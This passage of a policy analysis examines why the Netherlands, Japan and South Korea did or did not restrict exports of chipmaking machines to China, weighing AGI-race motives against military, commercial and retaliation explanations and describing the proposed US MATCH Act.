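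Dutch ministers have been reluctant to defend export controls on economic grounds. When a member of parliament asked in 2024 whether the minister agreed that the controls were not meant for economic purposes, the government answered that they served to strengthen security and prevent unwanted end use. That October, it came closer to giving an economic reason when it announced controls on other sensitive technologies. Klever wrote in *Nationale exportcontrolemaatregelen voor hoogwaardige en sensitieve technologieën* (2024) that national security was the main reason, but that the measures could also preserve a level playing field because other countries were adopting similar ones.

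The framework allows Dutch officials to consider technological leadership, but there is little sign that they have publicly cited it as the reason for refusing to license a machine. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much it counts in individual decisions because the government does not publish its reasoning on each licence. Schreinemacher also wrote in her 2022 letter that how officials weigh the aims can change over time.

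### AI and AGI in official Dutch texts

Some Dutch official texts from 2022 to 2026 cover export controls, and others cover AI. The main texts on controls are Schreinemacher's two letters, Klever's letter of October 2024 and the orders: the original order in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) and its successor of the same title (2025).

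Three Dutch government texts deal with AI. In December 2025 the Dutch government (2025) replied to its foreign policy advisers, who had urged it to keep European AI rules and build European alternatives. In June 2026 it answered questions about dependence on American firms, which were asked alongside others about AI's effects on future generations. *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* set out its foreign policy on AI a month later.

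| Text | References to AI | References to AGI or superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Letter on chip export controls, December 2022 | One, describing the American rules | None |
| Letter announcing the controls, March 2023 | None | None |
| Orders of June 2023, September 2024 and January 2025, with their explanations | None | None |
| Letter on other sensitive technologies, October 2024 | None | None |
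| Reply to foreign policy advisers, December 2025 | Throughout | AGI once, as a goal of the United States and China |
| Answers on AI and future generations, June 2026 | Throughout | Neither term, but one question about AI smarter than people |
| International AI strategy, July 2026 | Throughout | None |

The letters "AI" in the technical annex of each of the three orders refer to aluminium, whose chemical symbol is written there with a capital I instead of a small l. A keyword search for "AI" is therefore misleading. The entry concerns machines that deposit titanium aluminium carbide, a metal layer that sets the voltage at which a transistor switches on.

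Schreinemacher mentions AI only once in the letter of December 2022, when she explains what American companies may no longer export to China. She gives AI as an example of what the restricted technology is used for, but does not say that the Dutch government shares the concern.

#### The AGI race as other countries' goal

The cabinet's reply of December 2025 contains the clearest reference to an AGI race. The cabinet wrote that the race between the United States and China was redefining power in the world, and that enormous investments were going into being the first to achieve a breakthrough, such as AGI, and then staying dominant in AI. The foreign minister, whose ministry issues ASML's licences, signed the reply.

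The cabinet wanted a stronger European AI industry and rules that protect democracy. It did not conclude that the Netherlands should help one side win, and it welcomed cooperation on the American AI plan only where that matched Dutch priorities. It named Japan and South Korea, along with Britain and Canada, as possible partners in developing alternatives. The letter does not mention controls on chipmaking machines.

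Six months later a parliamentary committee asked what the government would do if AI became smarter than people, and at what point it would stop further development. The state secretary for economic affairs, Willemijn Aerdts, replied that AI was improving step by step and that the cabinet did not base its policy on any single scenario. She added that European law sets no limit beyond which AI development is forbidden, although the most powerful models face extra safety duties. If the cabinet had expected an imminent AGI race, it would probably have planned for that scenario in particular.

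In its July 2026 strategy, the cabinet wrote that the United States and China had long invested in AI because they believed a lead would determine who dominates the world. The cabinet described this rationale for a race without adopting it. It called the Dutch chip industry indispensable to the global AI supply chain, which gave the country economic and diplomatic advantages.

The strategy mentions export controls on AI applications with military uses, but not on chipmaking machines. A division between ministries cannot fully explain this omission, because the minister for foreign trade, who is responsible for export controls, was one of the three members of government who sent the strategy to the senate, according to the covering letter (Dutch government, 2026).

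The cabinet came closest to treating computing power itself as a danger in a passage on "compute governance", the supervision of the large computer systems that run AI. It wants to explore such supervision with like-minded countries to limit misuse and escalation, an aim that would apply to American data centres as well as Chinese ones. A government that feared an AGI race might also want this supervision, but the cabinet did not give that as its reason.

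In a letter about the chip industry, the Dutch government wrote that nobody can train or run AI models without chips. It made this point in a passage about falling behind economically, then described talks with AI entrepreneurs about a new industrial strategy.

There is stronger evidence that the Dutch government was concerned about military advantage from AI than about an AGI race. In its December 2025 reply, the cabinet cited a finding by the Dutch intelligence and counter-terrorism services that AI would probably strengthen nearly every existing threat to the country. It also named AI as one of five priorities for the defence industry. The "advanced military applications" in the export control orders could easily include AI, though the ministers never said so.

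### Japan's economic security law and its ministers

The Japanese parliament passed the Economic Security Promotion Act in May 2022, five months before the American rule. The law has four parts:

- securing supplies of critical goods
- checking equipment and services used in essential infrastructure, such as power grids
- supporting research on critical technologies
- keeping sensitive patent applications secret

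Japan controls exports of chipmaking machines under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, not the newer Economic Security Promotion Act. In December 2022 the government designated chips as critical goods under the newer law, which allowed it to subsidise their production in Japan. It could still use the older law to restrict what toolmakers sold to China.

The two policies are still related. METI treats export controls as one way of protecting Japan's technological base, alongside subsidies to strengthen it and cooperation with friendly countries, so a minister can describe machine controls as economic security policy. But that term covers almost anything the ministry does about technology, so one can infer little from the label alone about why it chose 23 types of machine to control.

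Japanese officials also want to make other countries depend on Japan, as well as reducing Japan's dependence on them. They call this strategic indispensability. According to Jiji Press's *Japan Minister Seeks Public-Private Economic Security Collaboration* (2026), Kimi Onoda, the economic security minister, told a symposium on 4 November 2026 that a revision of the law in June allowed the government to support services connected with critical materials, such as satellite launches. This would help Japan keep a key position in international supply chains.

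Japan's policy of staying indispensable gives it a reason to be careful with export controls. Tokyo Electron's machines make Japan indispensable only while foreign fabs can buy them. If Japan refuses too many sales, Chinese customers will look for other suppliers or help Chinese toolmakers improve. But Japan also loses its position if a Chinese company copies the machines it buys. The policy therefore supports controlling the machines that are hardest to replace and most useful to copy, and selling the rest.

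In a video message to the same symposium, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised bold policies to attract investment and talented people in AI and chips. She was using the language of technological leadership to describe what Japan would build at home.

#### A Japanese and American advantage in AI

On 15 October 2026, Japan's trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, called a chip project important to a joint effort by Japan and the United States to gain a "competitive advantage in the age of artificial intelligence", according to Tuoi Tre News' *U.S. chip project significant for Japan-U.S. AI edge* (2026). This is the best evidence that a Japanese minister saw AI as a contest. Akazawa heads METI, the ministry that decides on export licences for chipmaking machines.

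Akazawa was talking about part of the $550 billion in investment and loans that Japan had promised the United States in return for lower tariffs. This part would help the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries build the first of two plants in New York, at a cost of about $10 billion. Akazawa said the project would strengthen production of chips for uses such as AI data centres and improve both countries' economic security.

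Akazawa also had commercial benefits in mind. METI expected Tokyo Electron and another company to supply machines for the plants, and the Japanese chipmaker Renesas planned to buy some of their chips. He hoped that smaller Japanese suppliers would benefit too. GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced generations of chips in 2018, so its plants are unlikely to make the most powerful AI processors, and a government trying to reach AGI first would have had better investments to choose from.

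Akazawa's remark is still relevant because he described AI as a field in which Japan and the United States should gain an advantage together. That goal could be a reason to restrict chipmaking equipment for China as well as to fund a chip plant in New York. But Akazawa did not connect the goal to the controls, and he spoke more than three years after Nishimura had announced the first controls for a military reason.

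Japan's second list of controls, from 2025, is slightly more suggestive of concern about an AGI race, because it covers machines and also advanced processors of the kind used for AI. METI gave military diversion as its reason, and concern about military AI would explain why the processors were added. Concern about an AGI race would also require a belief about what the first country to build AGI would gain, and neither Akazawa's remark nor METI's explanation contains one.

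### South Korea's technology laws and AI policy

South Korea has protected industrial technology by law since 2006. The government designates "national core technologies", including methods for making memory chips. A company that developed such a technology with public money needs permission to transfer it abroad, while other companies must report a transfer in advance. A second law, in force since August 2022, supports strategic industries such as chips and protects their most important technologies more strictly.

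These laws mainly cover know-how, such as the recipe for a new generation of DRAM. Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with passing such information to the Chinese memory maker CXMT. The cases show that South Korea was willing to act against Chinese competitors when its own technological lead was at stake. It was much less willing to meet Washington's request for limits on machine sales, which would have protected a lead held mainly by foreign toolmakers.

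South Korea is promoting AI while regulating it. Kim writes in *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute* that President Lee Jae-myung's government has made AI and chip supply chains strategic priorities, developing AI at home while increasing investment in American data centres. The country's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, sets risk management duties for high-performance AI, and enforcement begins in stages in 2027. In March the government began distributing the first of 10,000 AI processors it had bought for a national pool.

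Lee wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. This is clearly an ambition for technological leadership. It is a sensible goal for a country that wants its companies to sell AI services and memory chips, but not for one in an AGI race, where third place would be worth almost nothing.

Kim, who has worked in export control compliance for more than twenty years, also finds that South Korean controls still focus on transfers of goods or technical information. They do not clearly cover a person who trains an AI model on a remote computer without receiving any documents. A government determined to control who reaches AGI would have reason to close this gap. But the gap is only weak evidence that Seoul lacks that aim, because the United States did not restrict remote access until November 2026.

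South Korea adopted no machine controls of its own, so it never had to justify any. Belief in an AGI race could have led it either to join the controls to help the United States, or to stay out so that Samsung and SK Hynix would be as rich as possible and could supply its own AI industry. Officials raised objections about retaliation and lost sales, which do not depend on such a belief.

### Could the race have mattered without appearing in the texts?

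Controls on chipmaking machines could have served an AGI race even if no allied minister ever mentioned one. Washington restricted these machines partly to keep China from making AI chips. If the Dutch and Japanese lists grew out of the US request for similar controls, US concern about AI influenced what was on them, whatever reasons the two governments stated in their orders.

Park (2026) writes in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the American controls aim to deny China the computing power for next-generation AI and advanced military capabilities. He says the controls can do little without the allies that make memory chips and chipmaking machines, and that the United States persuaded Japan to restrict its exports.

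The kinds of equipment controlled are partial evidence of whether the controls were aimed at AI. The Dutch list of January 2025 includes equipment that coats holes at least fifty times as deep as they are wide with an insulator of a certain strength. Holes of this shape are typical of DRAM, which AI processors need in large quantities but phones and ordinary computers also use. Fabs can likewise use the scanners and the machines that deposit the metal layers in transistors as easily for phone processors as for AI processors.

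The January 2025 list omits machines that bond chips on top of one another, which is weak evidence that it was not designed especially for AI. The Dutch company Besi is a leading maker of these machines, and some of AMD's AI processors use the technique. A government that wanted to stop China from making AI processors might well have controlled bonding machines first, but many AI processors did not use this kind of bonding.

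A government concerned about AI would also have to adopt lists that cover advanced chips in general, because a scanner that can print AI processors can also print phone processors. The objection is therefore partly right. Concern about AI in Washington probably influenced which machines the allies controlled, even if Schreinemacher and Nishimura were thinking only of weapons.

Sullivan and the bureau did not mention AGI when they explained American policy in 2022, though some officials may have had it in mind. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's adviser on AI, said in a March 2025 interview that AGI would bring profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities, and that the United States had to keep leading in AI. His remark makes it more likely that a race to AGI mattered to some people in the White House, but it does not show that they used this argument with the Dutch or Japanese governments,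 or that anyone in those governments accepted it.

#### How much the missing references count

The Dutch order does not mention AGI, but this is weak evidence that AGI was not a motive, because the law limited the reasons that could be included. The letters to parliament are stronger evidence, because Schreinemacher was free to mention other aims in them and did not mention AGI.

A calculation with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance that an AGI race influenced the Dutch decision. Suppose also that the order would have left AGI out 95% of the time if the race was an influence, and always if it was not. Finding no mention of AGI in the order then lowers the chance only to about 19%. If the letters would have left AGI out half the time with that influence and always without it, finding no mention there either lowers the chance to about 11%.

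The result depends heavily on the second guess. Schreinemacher's letter of December 2022 came with a confidential annex and confidential briefings, and she declined to discuss other governments' positions. If she would have kept AGI out of the public letters 80% of the time, the chance of an AGI motive falls only to about 16%. The absence of AGI from the letters therefore makes such a motive less likely but does not rule it out.

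It is hard to believe that AGI went from a specialist subject to a reason for Dutch export policy between OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the agreement in principle with Washington and Tokyo, which followed within two months. Schreinemacher described the Dutch framework to parliament the day after the release, but the cabinet had adopted it in December 2020, when few governments discussed AGI as a practical matter. American officials had been asking the Dutch to restrict ASML's sales since about 2018.

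Neither the timing nor the content of the later controls shows whether predictions of AGI influenced them. By the time the Netherlands and Japan extended their lists in 2025, AI companies were openly predicting AGI within a few years, and an American commission had proposed a Manhattan Project to build it. Dutch and Japanese officials could have taken such predictions seriously when they added inspection tools and memory equipment, but the original military reason and the wish to keep pace with American rules would also explain these additions.

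## How far pressure, sales and retaliation explain what allies did

The Dutch and Japanese governments gave a military reason for their controls. Three rival explanations are American pressure, protection of national companies and fear of Chinese retaliation. All three could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about when controls appear and what they cover.

| If the main cause was | Timing | Scope | Gaps |
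|---|---|---|---|
| Military risk | When a government learns of a danger | The machines that matter most to Chinese weapons, old or new | Only where the military risk is small |
| American pressure | Soon after an American request or rule | Close to the American list | Where Washington has not pushed |
| Protection of companies | Late, with time to fill orders | Machines that earn little in China | Best-selling machines, parts and servicing |
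| Fear of retaliation | At the same time as other countries | A short list that does not name China | Whatever would anger Beijing most |

### The talks from 2018 to January 2023

The clearest evidence of American pressure concerns a sale that the Dutch government first approved and then stopped. In 2018 it licensed ASML to ship an EUV scanner to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. At the time, the United States could require a licence for many foreign products bound for China if American parts made up more than 25% of their value. The Commerce Department audited the scanner, which cost about $150 million, and found that its American parts fell short of that threshold. American officials then pressed the Dutch government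 to stop the sale.

Pentagon officials met their Dutch counterparts at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. In June, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. Rutte visited the White House on 18 July. A deputy national security adviser raised the sale there, and Rutte received an intelligence report on what might happen if China acquired ASML's technology.

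ASML's licence expired on 30 June, eighteen days before the visit, so the meeting cannot have caused the expiry, though it may well have affected whether the licence was renewed. The Dutch government would normally have considered a renewal in the following eight weeks, but it issued no new licence.

The machine had not changed between the approval and the refusal, and American officials had spent about a year lobbying, so pressure is the most likely cause of the reversal. Rutte's motive is harder to establish. American officials had used an intelligence report to try to convince him, and the timing of the refusal does not show whether he came to share their worry or merely gave in.

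American aims soon grew beyond EUV. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all refuse by default to let companies sell EUV or immersion scanners to China. The commission wanted to limit China's output of chips at 16 nanometres and below, the chips it considered most useful for advanced AI. American officials were pressing both allies well before the October 2022 rule, according to The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China’s Access*.

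President Biden met Rutte and the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, separately in January 2023. Dutch and Japanese officials then travelled to Washington for talks with Jake Sullivan. People familiar with the talks told The Japan Times (2023) that the governments reached an agreement on 27 January and did not plan to announce it. Fear for ASML, Tokyo Electron and Nikon had helped prolong the talks, according to TechSpot's *Netherlands and Japan agree to restrict export of chipmaking tools to China*.

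The public record of these years is much thinner than the press accounts.

| Step | On the record | From anonymous sources |
|---|---|---|
| EUV sale, 2018–19 | A Dutch licence database, with the expiry and no renewal | The Pentagon meetings, Pompeo's appeal to Rutte and the intelligence report |
| Talks of January 2023 | A White House statement that they concerned the "safety and security of emerging technologies" | The agreement itself and the machines it covered |

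The White House statement appears in Silicon UK's *Japan, Netherlands ‘Join US China Chip Sanctions’*. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* reports that some officials preferred to call the result an "understanding" because the governments still had details to work out. CSIS's sources confirmed two parts: limits on advanced lithography machines, and a promise not to let Dutch and Japanese companies sell China what American firms no longer could. CSIS inferred the rest from American rules and Dutch law, and expected the understanding to cover EUV and immersion scanners, and perhaps components and advice.

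The rules that followed were milder. The first Dutch list left out older immersion scanners, and Japan reportedly did not adopt the American presumption of denial. Without the text of the agreement, outsiders cannot tell whether the allies had agreed to less than CSIS inferred or delivered less than they had promised.

In January 2025, Dutch Prime Minister Dick Schoof openly confirmed the American pressure. "The Biden administration pushed very hard," he said in an interview reported in Bloomberg Government's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). He expected the same from President Trump, but said the Netherlands and the United States were "aligned" on China. Japanese ministers have been less open. The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* (2023) describes months of American lobbying before Japan announced its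 controls on 23 items, but Nishimura denied that Japan was coordinating with Washington.

Washington may also have influenced the reasons allies gave for their controls. The US export rule of October 2022 emphasized nuclear weapons and missiles. CSIS considered those concerns genuine, but argued that by repeatedly stressing them, Washington also reminded the Dutch government that EU law lets it control unlisted goods that may help to make weapons of mass destruction. The Dutch order of 2023 mentioned such weapons but did not rely on that power.

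The first extension of the Dutch list fits the same pattern. Tighter US rules in October 2023 restricted shipments of ASML's NXT:1980Di, an older immersion scanner, according to Caixin Global (2026). Eleven months later, the Netherlands added older immersion scanners to its own list. The addition looks like compliance, but it also gave the Dutch government a say over exports of machines that Washington had already begun to control.

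American pressure therefore explains the timing of allied controls well, but it cannot be the whole cause. South Korea, which has large plants in China, received a similar request in 2024 and adopted no controls.

### What the companies stood to lose

If the Dutch and Japanese governments had cared only about their companies' sales, they might well have stayed out of the controls. American firms dominate several kinds of chipmaking machine, so competitors had little reason to spend billions of dollars developing their own. CSIS pointed out that the October 2022 rule could have given them a reason, because a Dutch or Japanese newcomer would have had the Chinese market for those machines to itself. The two governments gave up that opportunity when they promised not to replace American sales.

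Commercial interest better explains how the allies limited their controls. The largest Dutch and Japanese toolmakers came to depend heavily on Chinese customers in the years after the American rule.

| Company | Period | China's share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | 2022 | 14% |
| ASML | 2023 | 26% |
| ASML | 2024 | 36% |
| ASML | 2025 | 29% |
| ASML | 2026 (forecast) | about 20% |
| Tokyo Electron | Year to March 2023 | about 24% |
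| Tokyo Electron | April–June 2024 | 50% |
| Tokyo Electron | Year to March 2025 | about 42% |
| Tokyo Electron | January–March 2026 | 27% |

TrendForce gives ASML's share for 2022, and TechPowerUp quotes the 2023 figure from ASML's annual report. The next two figures come from ASML, and the forecast is from Quell (2026), *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. ASML's quarterly figures leave out servicing and tend to be a few percentage points higher.

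Tokyo Electron's sales in China almost doubled in two years, from more than ¥527 billion in the year to March 2023 (Statista, *Sales of Tokyo Electron Ltd. in fiscal year 2023, by region*, 2023) to ¥1.02 trillion in the year to March 2025 (Stock Analysis, *Tokyo Electron Limited (FRA:TKY)*). The two quarterly shares are from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, as cited in Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’* (2026).

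#### The surge of 2023

China's share of ASML's sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, as the Dutch licence requirement was taking effect, and was still 39% in the fourth. Chinese fabs had good reason to buy early, and CSIS reported that they were already doing so before the American rule.

Some of the surge, however, came from a backlog of orders. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, wrote in the annual report that over the previous two years Chinese customers had received far fewer scanners than they ordered. When other customers postponed deliveries in 2023, ASML filled the Chinese orders. Roger Dassen, the finance chief, said the sales came from orders placed in late 2022. The American rule appeared that October, so some of those orders may have been a rush to buy before the allies imposed their own controls.

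The Dutch timetable gave ASML ample time to make these deliveries. The government announced its controls in March 2023, applied them from September and let ASML keep shipping until the end of the year. On 1 January 2024 it revoked the licences for two advanced models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, according to TechNode (2024). China had almost ten months to take delivery of scanners that the order described as a danger to public security. The delay suggests that the government did not see every extra scanner as an urgent military threat. It does not prove that the government was protecting ASML, because new rules take months to draft and companies need notice.

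#### "No material effect"

On the day of the Dutch announcement, ASML said it did not expect the controls to have a material effect on its 2023 forecast or its longer-term scenarios (*Statement regarding additional export controls*, 2023). It assumed that the controls would cover only the NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners, and said that customers making mature chips could manage well with older models. It also said that its long-term scenarios depended more on worldwide demand than on where the buyers were.

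By January 2024 ASML expected export restrictions to reduce its Chinese sales by 10–15% that year. It later reported that China's share of its revenue had instead risen by ten percentage points, and that its DUV business in China was again stronger than it had expected in 2025.

ASML's statement of March 2023 is good evidence that the controls cost the company little. It is weaker evidence that the Dutch government designed them that way, because a list limited to the most dangerous scanners would also have spared the older models. ASML's last reason does not depend on which scanners were listed. If fabs elsewhere would buy the scanners that China could not, even a broader control might have cost the company little in the long run.

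China's share of sales has also fallen since 2024 partly for reasons other than the controls. ASML's sales to other countries have grown quickly with demand for AI chips, which lowers China's share even when sales to China hold steady. According to AllMind AI's *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, China's share at Tokyo Electron fell in early 2025 partly because the company had made some shipments a quarter early and partly because newer customers had finished their largest investments.

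Competition from Chinese toolmakers is another cause of falling sales in China. The combined Chinese sales of Japan's five largest toolmakers fell by at least 10% in the year to March 2026, the first such fall on record, according to TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026). Chinese chipmakers now have to buy more than half the equipment for new production lines from domestic suppliers. Sales fell fastest for machines that form circuits on the wafer. Japan's controls affect these machines most, but Chinese toolmakers are also gaining market share in them, so the sales figures don't show how much of the fall each caused.

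The Chinese state press blames the controls for pushing fabs towards Chinese tools. That is plausible, although Beijing was funding a domestic equipment industry long before Japan imposed its controls.

### What happened to Japan's exports

In *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, a paper presented at the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, the economists Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi tested the effect of Japan's export controls on 23 items. They note that chipmaking machines were Japan's second-largest export in 2022, worth $19 billion, out of 5,613 product categories.

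The economists used monthly customs data from January 2021 to December 2023. They compared exports to China with exports to the 42 countries and regions for which Japanese companies can still use a bulk licence. They also compared chipmaking machines with 27 similar products that the new rule did not cover, such as machines for making blank wafers. In simplified form, their model is

exports = exp(γ₁ × Announced + γ₂ × Enforced + controls)

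"Announced" equals 1 for Chinese purchases of chipmaking machines from April to July 2023, and "Enforced" equals 1 from August. The model controls for lasting differences between markets, changes in a country's overall demand, changes in worldwide demand for each product, and the American rule of October 2022. A coefficient γ corresponds to a change of 100 × (e^γ − 1) per cent.

If the controls had reduced trade noticeably, γ₂ would be negative. The economists found the opposite for chipmaking machines as a whole, but mixed results when they used more detailed Chinese import data.

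| Japanese sales to China | Period | Coefficient | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chipmaking machines | After announcement | 0.191 | +21% |
| All chipmaking machines | After enforcement | 0.562 | +75% |
| Wafer and mask inspection machines | After enforcement | 0.741 | +110% |
| Step-and-repeat aligners, a type of lithography machine | After enforcement | 1.632 | about five times as much |
| Physical vapour deposition machines | After enforcement | −1.043 | −65% |

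The 75% rise is statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 28% to 141%. It remained when the economists allowed for seasonal patterns and existing trends. The rise after the announcement is less certain.

Customs data don't fully separate controlled machines from uncontrolled ones, so the growth in exports doesn't show that export controls make exports grow. Japanese data put every kind of chipmaking machine under one code, so a rise in uncontrolled types can hide a fall in controlled ones. Chinese data have ten codes but still mix the two. The economists suggest that the aligners were probably older models for making power chips for electric cars. The only inspection machine on Japan's list checks EUV masks, and China hardly needs it without EUV scanners, so the growth in inspection machines must have come mostly from other types.

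Better customs codes would not fix another weakness in the comparison. The model controls for changes in China's overall demand and in worldwide demand for chipmaking machines, but not for a surge in Chinese demand for those machines, which occurred in 2023. Exports to the 42 favoured markets fell at the same time, mainly because Taiwan bought less, which makes the rise in exports to China look larger. The data also include only five months of enforcement.

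Hayakawa and colleagues conclude that the direct effect on trade was limited, which is consistent with Nishimura's forecast in March 2023 that companies would feel little impact. This finding does not explain why the effect was small, because a ministry would have written a narrow list whether it wanted to spare Tokyo Electron or was worried only about the most advanced chips.

### Machines already in Chinese factories

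Delays and narrow lists are fairly easy to reconcile with a military reason, but the servicing of machines already in China is harder to reconcile with one. A scanner installed in 2022 prints the same chips as an identical one that ASML may no longer deliver, so if those chips are dangerous in weapons, both scanners pose the same danger.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an advanced fab has 20 immersion scanners and orders two more. If the supplier refused the order, the fab would have 20 scanners instead of 22. If the supplier also withdrew its engineers and spare parts, and each scanner lost a quarter of its running time within a year, the fab's output would fall to that of 15 scanners. Ending service would therefore remove the output of five scanners, compared with two for refusing the order, and the loss would come sooner.

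In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted to limit Chinese firms' ability to repair or replace chipmaking equipment, as well as to buy more. The United States restricted services in October 2022, and ASML lists those limits among the constraints on its business. In April 2024 American officials were urging the Dutch government to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that Chinese firms had bought before the Dutch controls, according to Fortune (2024). ASML was still servicing machines in China in late 2026, when Congress was considering a bill to forbid it.

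The desire to protect companies explains this gap much more easily. Servicing and upgrades brought ASML €8.2 billion worldwide in 2025, a quarter of its revenue. A toolmaker that stops servicing machines it has sold also gives customers in other countries a reason to doubt its promises. Fear of retaliation would lead to the same policy, because shutting down working factories would provoke China far more than refusing new orders.

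The allied governments' rules and statements support the case for servicing chipmaking equipment in China, though more strongly for some factories than for others. These governments had narrower legal powers over services than the United States, so they could not simply copy the American restriction. This explains the gap between allied and American restrictions better in 2023 than in 2026, because a government that saw an urgent danger could have asked parliament for a new power in the meantime.

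They can also argue that most of the machines have nothing to do with advanced weapons. Wennink said the Chinese orders ASML filled in 2023 were for mature and mid-range chips. Ending all servicing would therefore disrupt the production of chips for cars and household appliances, which neither government has called a military threat. This is a good reason to keep servicing the fabs that make those chips, but not the ones where SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips with immersion scanners. Washington already distinguishes between advanced and older plants, and its allies could do the same.

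Letting foreign engineers keep servicing machines in China also has some security value. Engineers who visit a fab regularly learn something about how the customer uses its machines. If they left, Chinese technicians would have to learn the repairs themselves, which would make a later cut-off less effective. But the engineers' visits also keep the fab productive, and no public evidence shows that what they learn is worth more than the chips they help produce.

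In November 2026, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said the restrictions in the American bill went "far, far too far", Quell reports. He warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. His objections concerned the bill's breadth and the lost business, and did not rebut the military argument against servicing an advanced fab.

### Retaliation, feared and actual

Fear of Beijing mostly affected how the allies presented their controls. On the day the talks ended in January 2023, Rutte said the topic was so sensitive that "we only communicate in a very limited way", according to the South China Morning Post's *Joe Biden wins deal with Netherlands and Japan on China chip curbs*. CSIS thought all three governments were keeping quiet in the hope that China would be less likely to retaliate. The same hope would explain why neither ally named China in its rules.

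Fear of retaliation explains the content of Japan's controls less well. The list was broader than observers had expected, and Nishimura announced it one day before Japan's foreign minister left for China, the first such visit in more than three years. If the government had feared retaliation above all, it would probably have chosen a shorter list and announced it at another time.

China responded to the equipment controls mostly with protests. A foreign ministry spokeswoman condemned Japan's list in 2023, and the commerce ministry objected again when Japan issued its second list in April 2025. The most likely material response was China's restriction of exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, which began in August 2023, after the Japanese controls started and before the Dutch ones did. The timing is consistent with retaliation against the two allies, but the United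 States had also restricted chip exports to China, so the measure may not have been aimed at either of them.

Later Chinese measures were more severe, but they arose mainly from other disputes.

| Chinese measure | Reason Beijing gave | Most likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 40 Japanese entities placed on export control and watch lists, June 2026 | National security and oversight of dual-use goods | Taiwan |
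| Deposits on imports of a Japanese chip chemical, September 2026 | Dumping that harmed Chinese producers | Taiwan |

Relations between Japan and China deteriorated in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's armed forces could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. Beijing responded with a series of trade measures. *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that China put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on its watch list. The timing points to the quarrel over Taiwan rather than to Japan's 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment, although both governments justified their measures by citing security and goods with military uses.

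The September measure affects dichlorosilane, a gas that fabs use to deposit thin films of silicon and other materials. According to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026), Chinese importers of the Japanese product had to pay cash deposits of up to 99.2% of a shipment's value from 8 September. The deposits are provisional while China investigates whether Japanese companies sold the gas too cheaply. The article describes the investigation as one of Beijing's measures against Japan after Takaichi's remark and does not mention the equipment controls.

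Beijing could have had more than one motive for targeting a chipmaking gas. Japan leads the world in the ultrapure form, so its exporters are vulnerable, and Chinese producers gain if imports become more expensive. The choice shows that Japan's chip industry is a convenient target in a dispute that isn't about chips.

The Dutch had a similar experience in 2025, when China halted chip exports by Nexperia in response to a Dutch order over the company's management, not to the controls on ASML. Beijing agreed to resume the exports after talks between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits, eyes bright AI future* (2026). The Netherlands thus benefited from a deal between China and the United States, which was also pressing it to restrict ASML.

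These measures came after the decisions of 2023, so they cannot explain them. They could still make both governments more cautious about the next control, because ministers now know that China will use trade against them. So far there is no public sign that Japan has loosened its controls on chipmaking machines in response.

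## The MATCH Act and the allies' claim to decide for themselves

For years, American officials pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments over which machines to refuse China, but left them to issue the licences. The MATCH Act would end that arrangement for any ally whose controls fall short of a standard set by Congress. By early December 2026, the Dutch prime minister, trade minister and parliament had all objected.

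Congress has two versions of the bill. Republican senators Pete Ricketts and James Risch and Democratic senators Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April. A week later, Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, offered new wording for the House bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

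### How the bill would work

The House substitute would give officials led by the Commerce and State Departments 90 days to list the machines and factories that matter most. A machine or component counts as a "key chokepoint" if no country of concern (chiefly China) makes it both in large numbers and as well as the market leader.

The senators defined "as well as" by what a buyer would choose. Suppose a Chinese company sells an etching machine. If advanced chipmakers outside China would be as willing to use it for mass production as the leading non-Chinese machine, considering its cost, speed, reliability and precision, that type of machine is no longer a chokepoint. If the Chinese machine is cheap but breaks down too often, non-Chinese etching machines stay on the list.

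The House substitute also requires the list to include any equipment that the United States or any ally already licenses for export to China with a presumption of denial. The strictest existing rule in any supplier country would therefore apply to all of them. The list must also include a class of older scanners. Baumgartner's definition of that class omits one of the usual technical limits, apparently to cover immersion scanners regardless of how precisely they align patterns.

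The list of factories would cover:

- plants in China that make advanced chips
- plants of certain Chinese chipmakers already under American restrictions
- plants of Chinese toolmakers

Including the toolmakers would cut them off from foreign parts, a gap that the White House wanted to close in its 2025 AI plan.

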